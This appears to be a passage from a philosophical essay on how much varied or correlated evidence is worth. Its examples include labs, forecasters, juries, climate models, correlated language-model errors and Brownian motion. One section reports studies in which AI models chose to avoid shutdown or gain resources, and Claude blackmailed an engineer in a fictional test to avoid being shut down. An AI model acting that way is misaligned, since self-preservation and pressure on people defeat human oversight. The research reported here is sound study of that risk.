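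The article also criticises Bovens and Hartmann's model because a long run of agreeing reports from one instrument never gives a reason to suspect the instrument. In the first lake example, ten positive readings in a row would make it almost certain that the meter was reliable, since an unreliable one would very rarely produce them by chance. In the drug example, ten positive trials in a row from one team would make it about 90% likely that the team was biased, since a reliable team would get ten positive results only about 11% of the time even if the drug works.

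### What survives as a rule of thumb

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is false as a universal law but usable as a rule of thumb. Even in the worst version they studied, variety increases support in about three quarters of the parameter space. This is weak evidence about real cases, for the reason given earlier, and that version also uses the faulty scale for consequences. A more useful rule would distinguish the two kinds of variety.

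Changing the source is usually safer than using the same one again. When both reports concern the same consequence, changing the source fails to help only if an unreliable source would produce each report independently, or if the biased sources give better positive evidence than the reliable ones. If a faulty source would probably make the same mistake again, repeating the test with it gives little or no protection against error.

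Testing a different consequence with the same source is riskier. It works well if the hypothesis makes the second consequence likely, or if the source is unlikely to report that consequence whether or not it is true. Otherwise, a second positive report may be a reason to suspect the source. In the lake example, testing the fish with a second meter would be better than testing the mud with the first.

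The thesis compares sets of evidence in which every report is positive, but a scientist choosing a test doesn't yet know the result. Someone who has only one meter, which is either reliable or stuck, still has no reason to test the fish again, because the second reading is certain to match the first.

Testing the mud can be informative even though a positive reading would lower the probability of pollution. If the mud reading is negative, the meter can't be stuck on positive, so its earlier reading of the fish must have been correct. The probability of pollution then rises from 79% to 96%. This failed prediction supports the hypothesis more than a successful one would. Testing distilled water would check the meter more directly, and a negative reading would raise the probability of pollution to 97%.

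## How much correlated sources are worth

In the earlier poison test example, a one-in-five chance of a faulty kit kept the likelihood ratio below 5, however often we repeated the test. A similar limit applies to any group of sources that might share a fault, and with some simple assumptions we can work out how quickly the likelihood ratio approaches it.

### The ceiling set by a shared error

Suppose several laboratories test a well for a pesticide, and all of them buy their sample bottles from one supplier. If the pesticide is in the well, every laboratory finds it. If it isn't, the bottles contain traces of it with probability s, and then every laboratory reports a false positive. If neither the well nor the bottles contain the pesticide, each laboratory independently reports a false positive with probability f.

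If the pesticide is present, n laboratories are certain to report n positives. If it is absent, the probability of this is s + (1 − s)fⁿ. The likelihood ratio of n positive reports is therefore

1 / (s + (1 − s)fⁿ)

As n grows, fⁿ shrinks towards zero but s stays the same, so the ratio can never exceed 1/s.

Suppose s is 10% and f is 20%. Of 1,000 clean wells, 100 have contaminated bottles, and every laboratory reports false positives for those. For the other 900, one laboratory reports 180 false positives, but two laboratories both report false positives for only 36.

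| Laboratories | Clean wells (per 1,000) where all report a positive | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if we treat the laboratories as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 136 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 4 | 101 | 9.9 | 163 |

The ratio stays below 10 however many laboratories we add. Someone who initially gave the pesticide a probability of 20% should raise it to 71% after four positives. Treating the laboratories as independent would give 98%.

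More careful laboratory work would hardly help. Halving f would raise the ratio for four laboratories from 9.9 to just under 10, while halving s would raise it to about 19. So once a few laboratories agree, checking the bottles helps more than hiring another laboratory.

All this assumes that the laboratories never miss the pesticide. Suppose instead that each detects it only 90% of the time when the bottles are clean. Three unanimous positives then give the highest ratio, about 7. Ten give only about 4, because at least one of ten laboratories with clean bottles would probably have missed the pesticide.

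### The effective number of sources

Many sources give an estimate instead of a yes or no. Suppose n forecasters predict the size of a harvest. Each forecaster's error is zero on average and has variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The variance of their average forecast is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent forecasters it would be σ²/m. The n correlated forecasters are therefore as accurate as m independent ones, where

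m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Researchers usually credit the formula for the effective number of sources to the statistician Leslie Kish. Sixteen forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth 16/(1 + 15 × 0.6), or 1.6 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. We can think of each error as having a part that all the forecasters share and a part unique to that forecaster. Averaging cancels out the unique parts but leaves the shared part.

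The formula assumes that the forecasters are equally accurate and that every pair's errors are equally correlated. It also assumes that their errors average zero over many harvests. If they all overestimate every harvest by the same amount, the correlation between their errors won't show it, because correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for experts who advise a decision-maker. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they calculated how many independent experts would leave the decision-maker as uncertain as a given group of correlated experts would. They mostly assumed that errors follow a bell curve. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) makes the same assumption and attributes the correlations to shared information or similar methods.

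Clemen and Winkler describe the resulting upper limits on precision as "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit of 1/ρ for equally correlated experts who report probabilities. A large panel is therefore often not worth paying for, although *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that agreement between experts varies a lot by field.

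If errors follow a bell curve, we can also use the effective number to combine likelihood ratios. Suppose sixteen forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 all give the same figure, and one such forecast alone would favour a harvest of 12 million tonnes over one of 10 million by a ratio of 3. The effective number of forecasts is 1.6, so their combined ratio is 3 to the power of 1.6, or about 6. Multiplying the sixteen ratios as if the forecasts were independent would give about 43 million.

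For yes-or-no reports, the formula can overstate what correlated sources are worth. False positives at the clean wells have a correlation of 0.29, so by the formula a very large number of laboratories is worth 3.5 independent ones. But unanimous positives from those laboratories have a ratio of at most 10, which is less than the 13 from two independent laboratories. Rare errors that affect every source barely raise the average correlation, but they matter most when all the sources agree.

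### Juries that see the same evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is the most famous argument for consulting many people. It states that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 jurors is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.

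Real jurors see the same evidence, and sometimes it is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann divide cases into easy ones, where each juror has a probability p of being right, and hard ones, where that probability is only 1 − p. Jurors vote independently within each kind of case. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the proportion of cases that are easy.

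If 90% of cases are easy and p is 80%, one juror is right 74% of the time, a majority of three 82%, and a majority of eleven 89%. No jury can do better than 90%, because a large jury gets nearly all the hard cases wrong.

Jurors' votes are independent if we consider each body of evidence separately, but this doesn't rescue Condorcet's conclusion. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that we can then no longer assume that jurors are usually right. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security video, most jurors will probably be wrong. They conclude that larger groups are generally more reliable but practically never infallible.

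Even the first half of that conclusion depends on how often people are wrong in hard cases. Suppose 60% of cases are easy, with each juror right 95% of the time, and the rest are slightly misleading, with each juror right 45% of the time. A single juror is right in 75% of all cases. A huge jury is right in only 60%, because when each juror is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

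### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists often run many models of the atmosphere and oceans and look for results the models agree on. But modelling groups borrow from one another. The Norwegian model NorESM uses an atmosphere adapted from an American model, and the first versions of Australia's ACCESS model used one from the British Met Office. Groups that write their own code may still make similar assumptions about, for example, how to approximate clouds too small for the model to represent directly.

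In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated how many independent models a set of 24 climate models was equivalent to. They compared the models' simulations of the twentieth-century climate with observations and examined how similar the errors were. Their estimates ranged from 7.5 to 9, depending on the method. Similarities between models from the same research centre explained only part of the reduction, since models across the whole set had similarities.

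A small correlation can produce a loss of this size. By the formula for the effective number, an average correlation of about 0.09 would reduce 24 models to an effective 8.

Reto Knutti and colleagues have also drawn family trees of climate models based on how similar their results are. Models that share an atmospheric component or come from the same centre tend to sit close together on these trees, as do new models and their predecessors.

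Harris (2021) argues in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* that climate scientists looking for a measure of independence have assumed, without defending it, that agreement between models deserves more trust the more the models differ. This criticism is fair, since a model may differ from the others because it is worse, and two models may give similar results because both represent the climate well. Comparing the models' errors, as Pennell and Reichler did, avoids the second problem. But scientists can only do this for climates they have observed, and models whose errors differ for the twentieth century could still share an error about a much warmer world.

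### Language models that make the same mistakes

Shared errors are easier to measure in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because researchers can ask many models thousands of questions with known answers. These errors matter in practice because people often have several models answer a question, or grade another model's work, hoping their mistakes will cancel out.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and the other 349 models and about 12,000. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared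 with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random choice is a low standard for comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even students who had never met would agree on them more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will also seem to share a mistake, which may partly explain why accurate models agree so much.

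Comparisons with people help with the first of these problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors have an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster, human or AI, wrong in the same direction. By the formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

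In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, then repeated the test with other sentences and with a task in which the models chose the better of two explanations.

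| Task | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of sentences | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Second set of sentences | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Explanations | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Nine independent judges, as accurate individually as the models, would have got about 94% of the first set right. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli calculates that unanimous independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

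Kohli tested whether the shortfall arose because some items were hard for everyone. Grouping items by how much the 100 people had disagreed about them explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with finer groups. Human annotators were also less correlated than the models, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three tasks. Some of the models' shared "errors" may still have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

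Studies of more specialised tasks have had similar results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models are worth about 1.6 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

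Some of the models in these studies, such as GPT-4o, are now old. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so newer models may be no more independent.

### Shared training text about AI

AI companies train their models on much of the same internet text, including science fiction and safety research in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. If models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, similar misbehaviour in several of them may partly have a common cause.

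*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea on four small language models that differed only in the text about AI they learned from. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text with invented documents added, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other. The researchers then described situations to each model and offered it two actions, one of them harmful. The harmful action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would serve many different goals.

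| Training text | Harmful choices in situations like those in the invented documents | Harmful choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The lower figures for the second model are the best evidence that ordinary discussion of AI makes models behave worse. Adding more text about bad AIs had a small effect in the first kind of situation and no effect in the second kind.

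The researchers then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. In one later test, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs now also made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and they acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are a simple test of how an AI would behave.

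OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up in which researchers trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini on the invented documents, and then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on documents about good AIs still did better than the copy trained on documents about bad ones. In more realistic tests, where the model acted as an agent, these two copies and one trained on neither set of documents did about equally well on average.

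In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why the company's model Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They suspect that Claude had learned what to expect of AIs largely from science fiction, partly because it misbehaved more often in another test when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. That doesn't prove that earlier text caused the behaviour, since a treatment can work without removing the original cause.

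These experiments make shared text a plausible common cause of misbehaviour, though how strongly it affects the most capable models is uncertain. Anyone who counts similar behaviour in five models as five observations, including in experiments on power-seeking, has to allow for this common cause, as with the shared bottles.

### Measuring dependence and correcting for it

Correlated sources are still worth something. In the well example, the second laboratory doubles the likelihood ratio. Kohli's panel did little better than its best member on the first task, but someone who doesn't know the answers can't tell which member is best. The panel got 72.0% of those items right and the average judge got 67.5%, so using the panel was better than picking a judge at random.

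We can sometimes correct for dependence. Suppose seven models vote and five are versions of the same model. In a simple majority vote, those five decide the result whenever they agree. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes that each family of related models vote among themselves first, and then each family casts one vote. This should help if errors are more similar within families than between them, each family is right more often than wrong, and some families are much larger than others.

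The correction is harder if we don't know which sources are correlated. Twenty yes-or-no sources can produce more than a million combinations of reports, and we would need to know how likely each one is if the hypothesis is true and if it's false. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that the number of past cases needed to learn how to combine experts' reports can grow exponentially with the number of experts. That number needn't grow at all if the experts are conditionally independent.

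Even a good correction can't supply information that the sources lack. Kohli tried several established ways of combining the judges' votes, and none closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. He also cites a method by Zhao and colleagues that accounts for correlations between judges and reduces errors by up to 25%, which is useful but leaves most of the errors.

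Knowing how dependent the sources are at least protects us from overconfidence. Measuring dependence directly requires a record of past successes and failures, which climate scientists have for the twentieth century and AI researchers have for questions with an answer key. For a hypothesis with no such record, we have to use what we know about the sources to work out which errors they might share, and look for a source that wouldn't share them. A fifth laboratory with the same bottles would raise the likelihood ratio only from 9.9 to just under 10, while one that bought its bottles elsewhere, with the same risk of contamination, would raise it to 35.

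## Diversity as the exclusion of rival explanations

Buying sample bottles from a second supplier helps because it tests one explanation of the earlier positives, that the first supplier's bottles were contaminated. Some philosophers think useful variety generally works like this. On their view, two items of evidence don't have to be independent in any of the senses above, but they must exclude different rival explanations.

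Horwich uses the example of Snell's law in *Probability and Evidence*. Under this law, when light passes from one material into another, the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction are always in the same ratio for that pair of materials. A hundred experiments with air and glass at many angles support the law less than a hundred that also vary the materials and the temperature, because only the wider set excludes the rival hypothesis that the law holds just for air and glass.

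In Horwich's formal version, which Schupbach sets out, the hypothesis H guarantees both the varied evidence and the narrow evidence, and a list of rivals covers every other possibility. It follows that

P(H | varied) / P(H | narrow) = P(narrow) / P(varied)

If H is true, both the varied and the less varied evidence are certain, so their overall probabilities can differ only because rival hypotheses give them different probabilities. The varied evidence therefore supports H more if plausible rivals make that evidence less probable than the less varied evidence.

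*Wayne, Horwich, and Evidential Diversity* (Fitelson 1997) examines an apparent counterexample from the philosopher Andrew Wayne. A hypothesis starts with a probability of 20%, and both its rivals make the varied evidence less likely than the narrow evidence. Yet the narrow evidence raises the hypothesis's probability to 21%, while the varied evidence lowers it to 11%, because the varied evidence doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. Fitelson therefore compares only bodies of evidence that support the hypothesis and are equally probable if it is true. He proves that the varied evidence then always gives more support.

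Evidence can look varied without excluding more rivals. Suppose H is a wavy curve and its only rival is a straight line. Widely spaced measurements might all fall where the two cross, and so fit both. Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, constructs similar cases for many ways of measuring variety, and concludes that Horwich's approach supports the variety-of-evidence thesis only in a narrow domain. Excluding plausible rivals may still be useful, but we can't tell whether evidence is usefully varied until we know what the rivals are.

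### A worked example with two rivals

Suppose a tenant hears a faint hum and suspects a pipe in the wall. It could also be her fridge or her neighbour's fan. Out of 400 flats like hers, the hum comes from a pipe in 200, the fridge in 100 and the fan in 100.

Suppose a woman hears a hum in her kitchen and thinks there is a 50% chance that it comes from a pipe, a 25% chance that it comes from the fan, and a 25% chance that it comes from the fridge. She switches off the fridge and listens again. If the hum comes from the pipe or the fan, she has a 90% chance of hearing it. If it comes from the fridge, she has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking she hears it. She is therefore 90% likely to think she hears the hum if the pipe is the source and 50% likely if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If she does think she hears it, the probability that the pipe is the source rises from 50% to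 64%.

For her second test, she could switch off the fridge again or ask the neighbour to switch off the fan. The fan test has the same error rates, so either test alone would have a ratio of 1.8. We also assume that once we know the source of the hum, the result of one test doesn't change the probability of the other result. The table counts the flats in which she hears the hum both times.

| Tests | Pipe | Fridge | Fan | Likelihood ratio | Probability of pipe |
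|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge off twice | 162 | 1 | 81 | 1.98 | 66% |
| Fridge off, then fan off | 162 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 90% |

Switching off the fridge twice barely helps, because the fan hypothesis predicts both results. Switching off the fridge once and the fan once helps more, because each rival hypothesis predicts one result and makes the other unlikely.

If the two results had been conditionally independent, the ratio would have been 1.8 × 1.8, or 3.24. Neither pair gives this figure, because "it isn't the pipe" combines two rivals, the fan and the fridge. If we know that it isn't the pipe, hearing the hum with the fridge off makes the fan nine times as likely as the fridge. This raises the probability of hearing the hum again with the fridge off from 50% to 82%, and lowers the probability of hearing it with the fan off from 50% to 18%.

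Given that it isn't the pipe, the results would be independent only if at least one of them were equally likely under both rivals, and that result couldn't help tell the rivals apart. For a similar reason, two readings of a length are correlated when we know only that the length isn't 7 cm. So when a hypothesis has several rivals, results usually aren't independent given that it is false, but this dependence can make the evidence stronger or weaker.

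### The experiments on Brownian motion

In June 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw through a microscope that particles from the pollen of the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella* were moving about in water. The molecular explanation is that water molecules constantly strike the particles from all sides. Brown's *Brief Account of Microscopical Observations* describes how he went from studying this one pollen to studying powdered rock in a single summer.

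After watching repeatedly, Brown was satisfied that neither currents nor evaporation caused the motion of the *Clarkia* particles. But these particles were unusually large and oblong, which might have explained why they moved. He then examined pollen from many other plant families. Some of their particles were round, and these moved too, so the oblong shape of the *Clarkia* particles wasn't the cause.

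Particles from plants that had been dead for a century also moved, which ruled out the life of the plant as an explanation. For a time Brown thought the motion was peculiar to pollen, and he tried to use it to identify the male organs of mosses and horsetails. Then he accidentally crushed some horsetail seeds and released many more moving particles. Crushed moss leaves gave the same result, so the motion was not specific to male organs.

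Brown next suspected that he was seeing the elementary particles of living matter that the naturalist Buffon had proposed. As he expected, he found moving particles in every plant and animal tissue he tried. But he also found them in petrified wood, which led him to crush some window glass. Glass, metals, meteorites and a fragment of the Sphinx all produced moving particles, which excluded any explanation that applied only to organic matter.

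Other experiments changed the particles' surroundings. In *Remarks on Active Molecules* (1829), Brown reported shaking water with almond oil to make tiny drops that lasted more than an hour, whereas in air they would have evaporated in under a minute. Some drops contained only one particle, and it still moved. Neither evaporation nor attraction between particles was therefore necessary for the motion. Later experimenters also observed it in other liquids, which ruled out any cause peculiar to water.

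*Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (Perrin, 1910) describes further tests that the physicist Louis Georges Gouy published in 1888. Brownian motion was the same at night in the countryside as by day near a busy street, which excluded traffic vibrations as the cause. It continued after the liquid had had ample time to reach an even temperature, which excluded convection. Reducing the light a thousandfold made no difference either.

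Schupbach points out that these experiments fail every probabilistic test of independence. Motion in water made motion in another liquid more likely, because the two experiments were otherwise almost identical. If the lighting had misled observers of pollen, it would probably have misled observers of dust too. Each new pollen also added less support than the one before. Even if the molecular explanation had been false, motion in one pollen would have made motion in the next more likely, since the cause might have been something all pollen shares.

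Brown didn't vary his equipment either, as he made all the observations he reported from 1827 with one lens. The experiments still supported the molecular explanation because each one changed something that a rival explanation depended on.

### Schupbach's five conditions

Schupbach thought Horwich's account needed several changes. Scientists usually want to know what one more result would add, rather than how two finished bodies of evidence compare. Their hypothesis may not guarantee the evidence and may be compatible with its rivals, and they can rarely list all the rivals.

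In 2018 Schupbach proposed five conditions under which a new result adds support for a hypothesis H. In the glass dust case, H is the molecular explanation, and its rival H′ is a vital force in organic matter.

1. **Past detections.** Scientists have already detected a result in one or more ways, such as motion in several kinds of pollen. Call this evidence E.
2. **Success.** H explains E, and so does H′.
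3. **Competition.** Either H and H′ can't both be true, or H no longer helps to explain E once we accept H′.
4. **Discrimination.** Given E, H would strongly explain detecting the result in a certain new way, and H′ would strongly explain *not* detecting it.
5. **New detection.** Scientists try the new way and detect the result.

To make "explain" exact, Schupbach uses a measure that he developed with Jan Sprenger. The power of a hypothesis h to explain a fact e is

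[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

This runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if h guarantees e, and 0 if h has no bearing on e. "Explains" means that the power is above 0, and "strongly explains" means that it is close to 1.

In the tenant's first test, for example, she would hear nothing with the fridge off in 120 of the 400 flats, and the fridge is the source in 90 of those (75%). She would hear a hum in the other 280, and the fridge is the source in only 10 of those (3.6%). The fridge hypothesis therefore has a power of 0.91 to explain silence.

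When all the conditions hold, the new detection is almost certain if H is true and almost impossible if H′ is true. Schupbach also includes a catch-all hypothesis, C, which covers every explanation other than H and H′. If H and H′ can't both be true, then

P(H | E and new detection) ≈ P(H | E) / [P(H | E) + c × P(C | E)]

where c is the probability of the new detection if C is true and E is already known. The bottom of the fraction leaves out H′, so it is less than 1, and the probability of H must rise.

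Suppose that after the pollen experiments H has a probability of 30%, H′ has 50% and C has 20%. Seeing glass dust move then rules out H′. If H and C both make the motion certain, the probability of H rises to 60%. If C makes it only 50% likely, H rises to 75%. Excluding a rival that had only a 1% chance would have made little difference. The gain therefore depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it explained the earlier evidence.

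Excluding a rival can also count against H if both could be true. Molecules and a vital force might both have moved the pollen, so excluding the vital force also excludes one way for the molecular explanation to be true. Schupbach replies that the pollen gave H little support as long as the vital force might explain its movement, so H will typically gain more than it loses. A simpler reply is that if glass dust is almost certain to move under H and almost certain not to under H′, we must already think it very unlikely that both are true.

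### Whether near-certain detections teach anything

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen argues that the discrimination condition is too strong. Scientists who are almost certain that a result will survive a change must already think the change is irrelevant, so they learn very little when the result does survive.

This objection seems mistaken for experiments like Brown's. The condition requires the detection to be almost certain *if H is true*, not almost certain overall. A physicist who thought the molecular explanation and the vital force equally likely would give glass dust about a 50% chance of moving, and would learn a great deal from seeing it move.

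The objection is stronger for mathematical models, which are Lehtinen's main concern. Suppose H is the hypothesis that an assumption shared by several models helps produce their common result. H can be true whether or not the result also depends on some simplification in those models, so someone certain of H could still be unsure whether the result would hold without that simplification.

But near-certainty isn't necessary, because once we know E, a new detection supports H whenever it is more probable if H is true than if H is false. In the tenant's first test, the pipe hypothesis's power to explain the hum was only 0.59, yet the fridge and fan tests together still had a likelihood ratio of 9. Lehtinen allows that a version of Schupbach's proof might work with a weaker assumption.

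Weakening the condition removes the guarantee that H will gain. If H makes the new detection 90% likely and the catch-all makes it 99% likely, H can lose probability even though the result excludes H′. This happens if H′ was already very improbable, because excluding it frees little probability for H to gain.

### Rivals that explain all the evidence

The tenant's hum might also be in her own ears, in which case she would hear it whatever she switched off. Suppose this is true in 20 more flats. After the fridge and fan tests, there are 162 flats where the source is the pipe, 18 where it is the fridge or the fan, and 20 where it is her ears. The probability that the source is the pipe is now 81% instead of 90%. More than half of the remaining doubt is about her ears, and switching off more appliances won't reduce that part.

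This is the same kind of limit that contaminated bottles put on how much agreement between laboratories can confirm. Considering rival explanations at least shows her that the next step is to ask a friend to listen.

Brown's evidence had a similar gap. He used a single lens, so an optical illusion could have explained the motion of pollen, glass and metal alike. Testing another hundred minerals with the same lens would not have ruled this out. By 1829 Brown and others had repeated many of the observations with different microscopes.

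No such test exists for some rivals. As we saw with Perrin's measurements, evidence can't favour the molecular theory over the hypothesis that observations merely come out *as if* there were molecules.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

According to Perrin, Gouy's work established that "no other cause of the movement could be imagined". Mill's objection to the ether applies here too, since the true cause might be one that nobody had imagined.

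Brown's investigation supports Mill. Partway through, Buffon's theory of living particles seemed to fit everything Brown had seen. It led him to expect moving particles in all organic tissue, and he found them there. The true explanation wasn't among those he was considering. Two years later he had excluded the main causes other writers had proposed, but he still described the particles' movements as "motions for which I am unable to account".

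Schupbach's catch-all leaves room for such explanations, and Landes suggests that Horwich could add one too. But this doesn't remove the problem. In the example with glass dust, if C predicts the motion as well as H does, excluding the vital force doubles the probability of H from 30% to 60% and that of C from 20% to 40%, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 2. It is also hard to say how well C predicts anything, because nobody knows what explanations it contains.

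A better reply is that one test can exclude a whole class of explanations. The movement of the glass dust counted against every theory on which only organic matter moves, including theories that nobody had yet put forward. Schupbach allows H′ to be such a class. This is a good reason to vary conditions that nobody particularly suspects, such as the temperature in tests of Snell's law.

Still, all the experiments used a liquid, so they couldn't exclude an unknown cause common to all liquids. They mainly showed that the motion came from something inside the liquid. Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number were better evidence that the cause was molecules, because several didn't involve a liquid.

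## Whether theorems and models count as evidence

Scientists also tend to trust a result more when they can derive it from several different models, even though this takes no new observations like those Brown and Perrin made through a microscope. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) traces this idea to the biologist Richard Levins. Every model simplifies, so a result might come from the simplifications instead of from anything real. In 1966 Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

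Philosophers call a result derivationally robust when it follows from several models that share a core but differ in their auxiliary assumptions. They disagree about whether this robustness is a reason to believe the result is true of the world. This matters for instrumental convergence because part of the case for it consists of theorems.

### The Volterra principle

During the First World War there was less fishing in the Adriatic, and predatory fish became more common there. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka had also found:

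growth of prey = rV − aVP

growth of predators = baVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey multiply at rate r and the predators die at rate m. How easily predators catch prey is measured by a, and b is how many new predators each catch supports. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, but on average there are m/(ab) prey and r/a predators.

Suppose fishing kills a fraction δ of both populations each year. This lowers r by δ and raises m by δ, so the average number of prey *rises* to (m + δ)/(ab), while the average number of predators falls to (r − δ)/a. Less fishing has the opposite effect and favours the predators, as in the Adriatic.

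The model's core assumption is that the two populations are negatively coupled, meaning that more predators slow the growth of the prey and more prey speed up the growth of the predators. Other assumptions are auxiliary, for example that prey can't hide. The table shows what happens when we replace some of them. It uses r = 1, a = 0.01, b = 0.1 and m = 0.5, and fishing that kills 20% a year.

| Model | Prey without → with fishing | Predators without → with fishing |
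|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 → 700 | 100 → 80 |
| 100 prey can always hide | 600 → 800 | 120 → 91 |
| Enough food for only 2,000 prey | 500 → 700 | 75 → 45 |
| Crowded predators kill one another | 2,500 → 2,300 | 100 → 80 |

Hiding places and limited food change the numbers, but fishing still increases the prey and reduces the predators. This is the Volterra principle: other things being equal, anything that kills both species of a negatively coupled pair in proportion to their numbers helps the prey and harms the predators.

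The last row shows why the principle needs the words "other things equal". In that row, each predator adds 0.02 to the death rate of all the predators. Fishing removes 20 predators, which prevents more deaths from crowding among the rest than fishing causes. The remaining predators therefore need fewer prey to maintain their numbers. The populations are still negatively coupled, but the prey decline. Lehtinen notes that the principle is only somewhat robust to changes in this assumption.

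### The objection that nobody has observed anything

Adding a row to that table required no new data on fish. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that derivational robustness therefore can't change how well the data support a result. If the catches from the Adriatic make the Volterra principle more likely, they do so to the same degree whether the principle follows from one model or ten.

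Orzack and Sober sharpened the objection in 2025 with Brian McLoone. If a model's equations entail a result, the statement that they do is a logical truth, or tautology. Standard probability theory gives every tautology T a probability of 1, so P(H | T) = P(H) for any hypothesis H, and learning T can't support H. According to McLoone and colleagues, every account on which robustness confirms a result conditions on tautologies in this way.

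The standard theory describes someone who already knows every logical truth, which no real person does. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it. He learned a logical fact, that general relativity implied the observed figure, and this was an excellent reason to believe the theory. Philosophers call this logical learning. McLoone and colleagues leave room for it by inviting defenders of robustness to try non-standard approaches to probability.

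Mercury is an easy case because the derived result matched an observation. But logical learning can also affect what we should think about something we haven't observed. Suppose an ecologist has seen only Volterra's original model. She thinks there is a 40% chance that its result comes from the coupling and a 60% chance that it depends on some unrealistic simplification. She gives the result an 80% chance of holding in the real sea if the coupling is responsible, and 30% if a simplification is. Her overall probability that the result holds in the real sea is therefore 50%.

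She then works out the model with hiding places. She was sure the result would survive if it came from the coupling, and gave it a 20% chance otherwise. It survives, so her confidence that the coupling is responsible should rise to 77%, and her confidence that the result holds in the sea to 68%.

So Orzack and Sober are right that she has no new data, but she can now make better use of what she already knew about fish. That knowledge also limits her confidence, which can't rise above 80%, her figure for the case where the coupling is certainly responsible, however many models she tries. If she had no idea whether real fish behave like the model, she would have no reason to give different figures for the two cases, and she would learn nothing about the sea from the derivation.

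### Whether models are like measuring instruments

In 2010, Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended robustness with an argument about independence. They distinguished three kinds of assumption. Some describe the mechanism under study, such as the coupling between predators and prey. "Galilean" assumptions set aside other real causes, such as a shortage of food. "Tractability" assumptions, such as an exact formula for how fast predators catch prey, only make the mathematics manageable. If a result disappears when the modeller adds a real cause, the modeller has learned something about that cause, but if it disappears when the modeller changes a convenient formula, it was probably an artefact.

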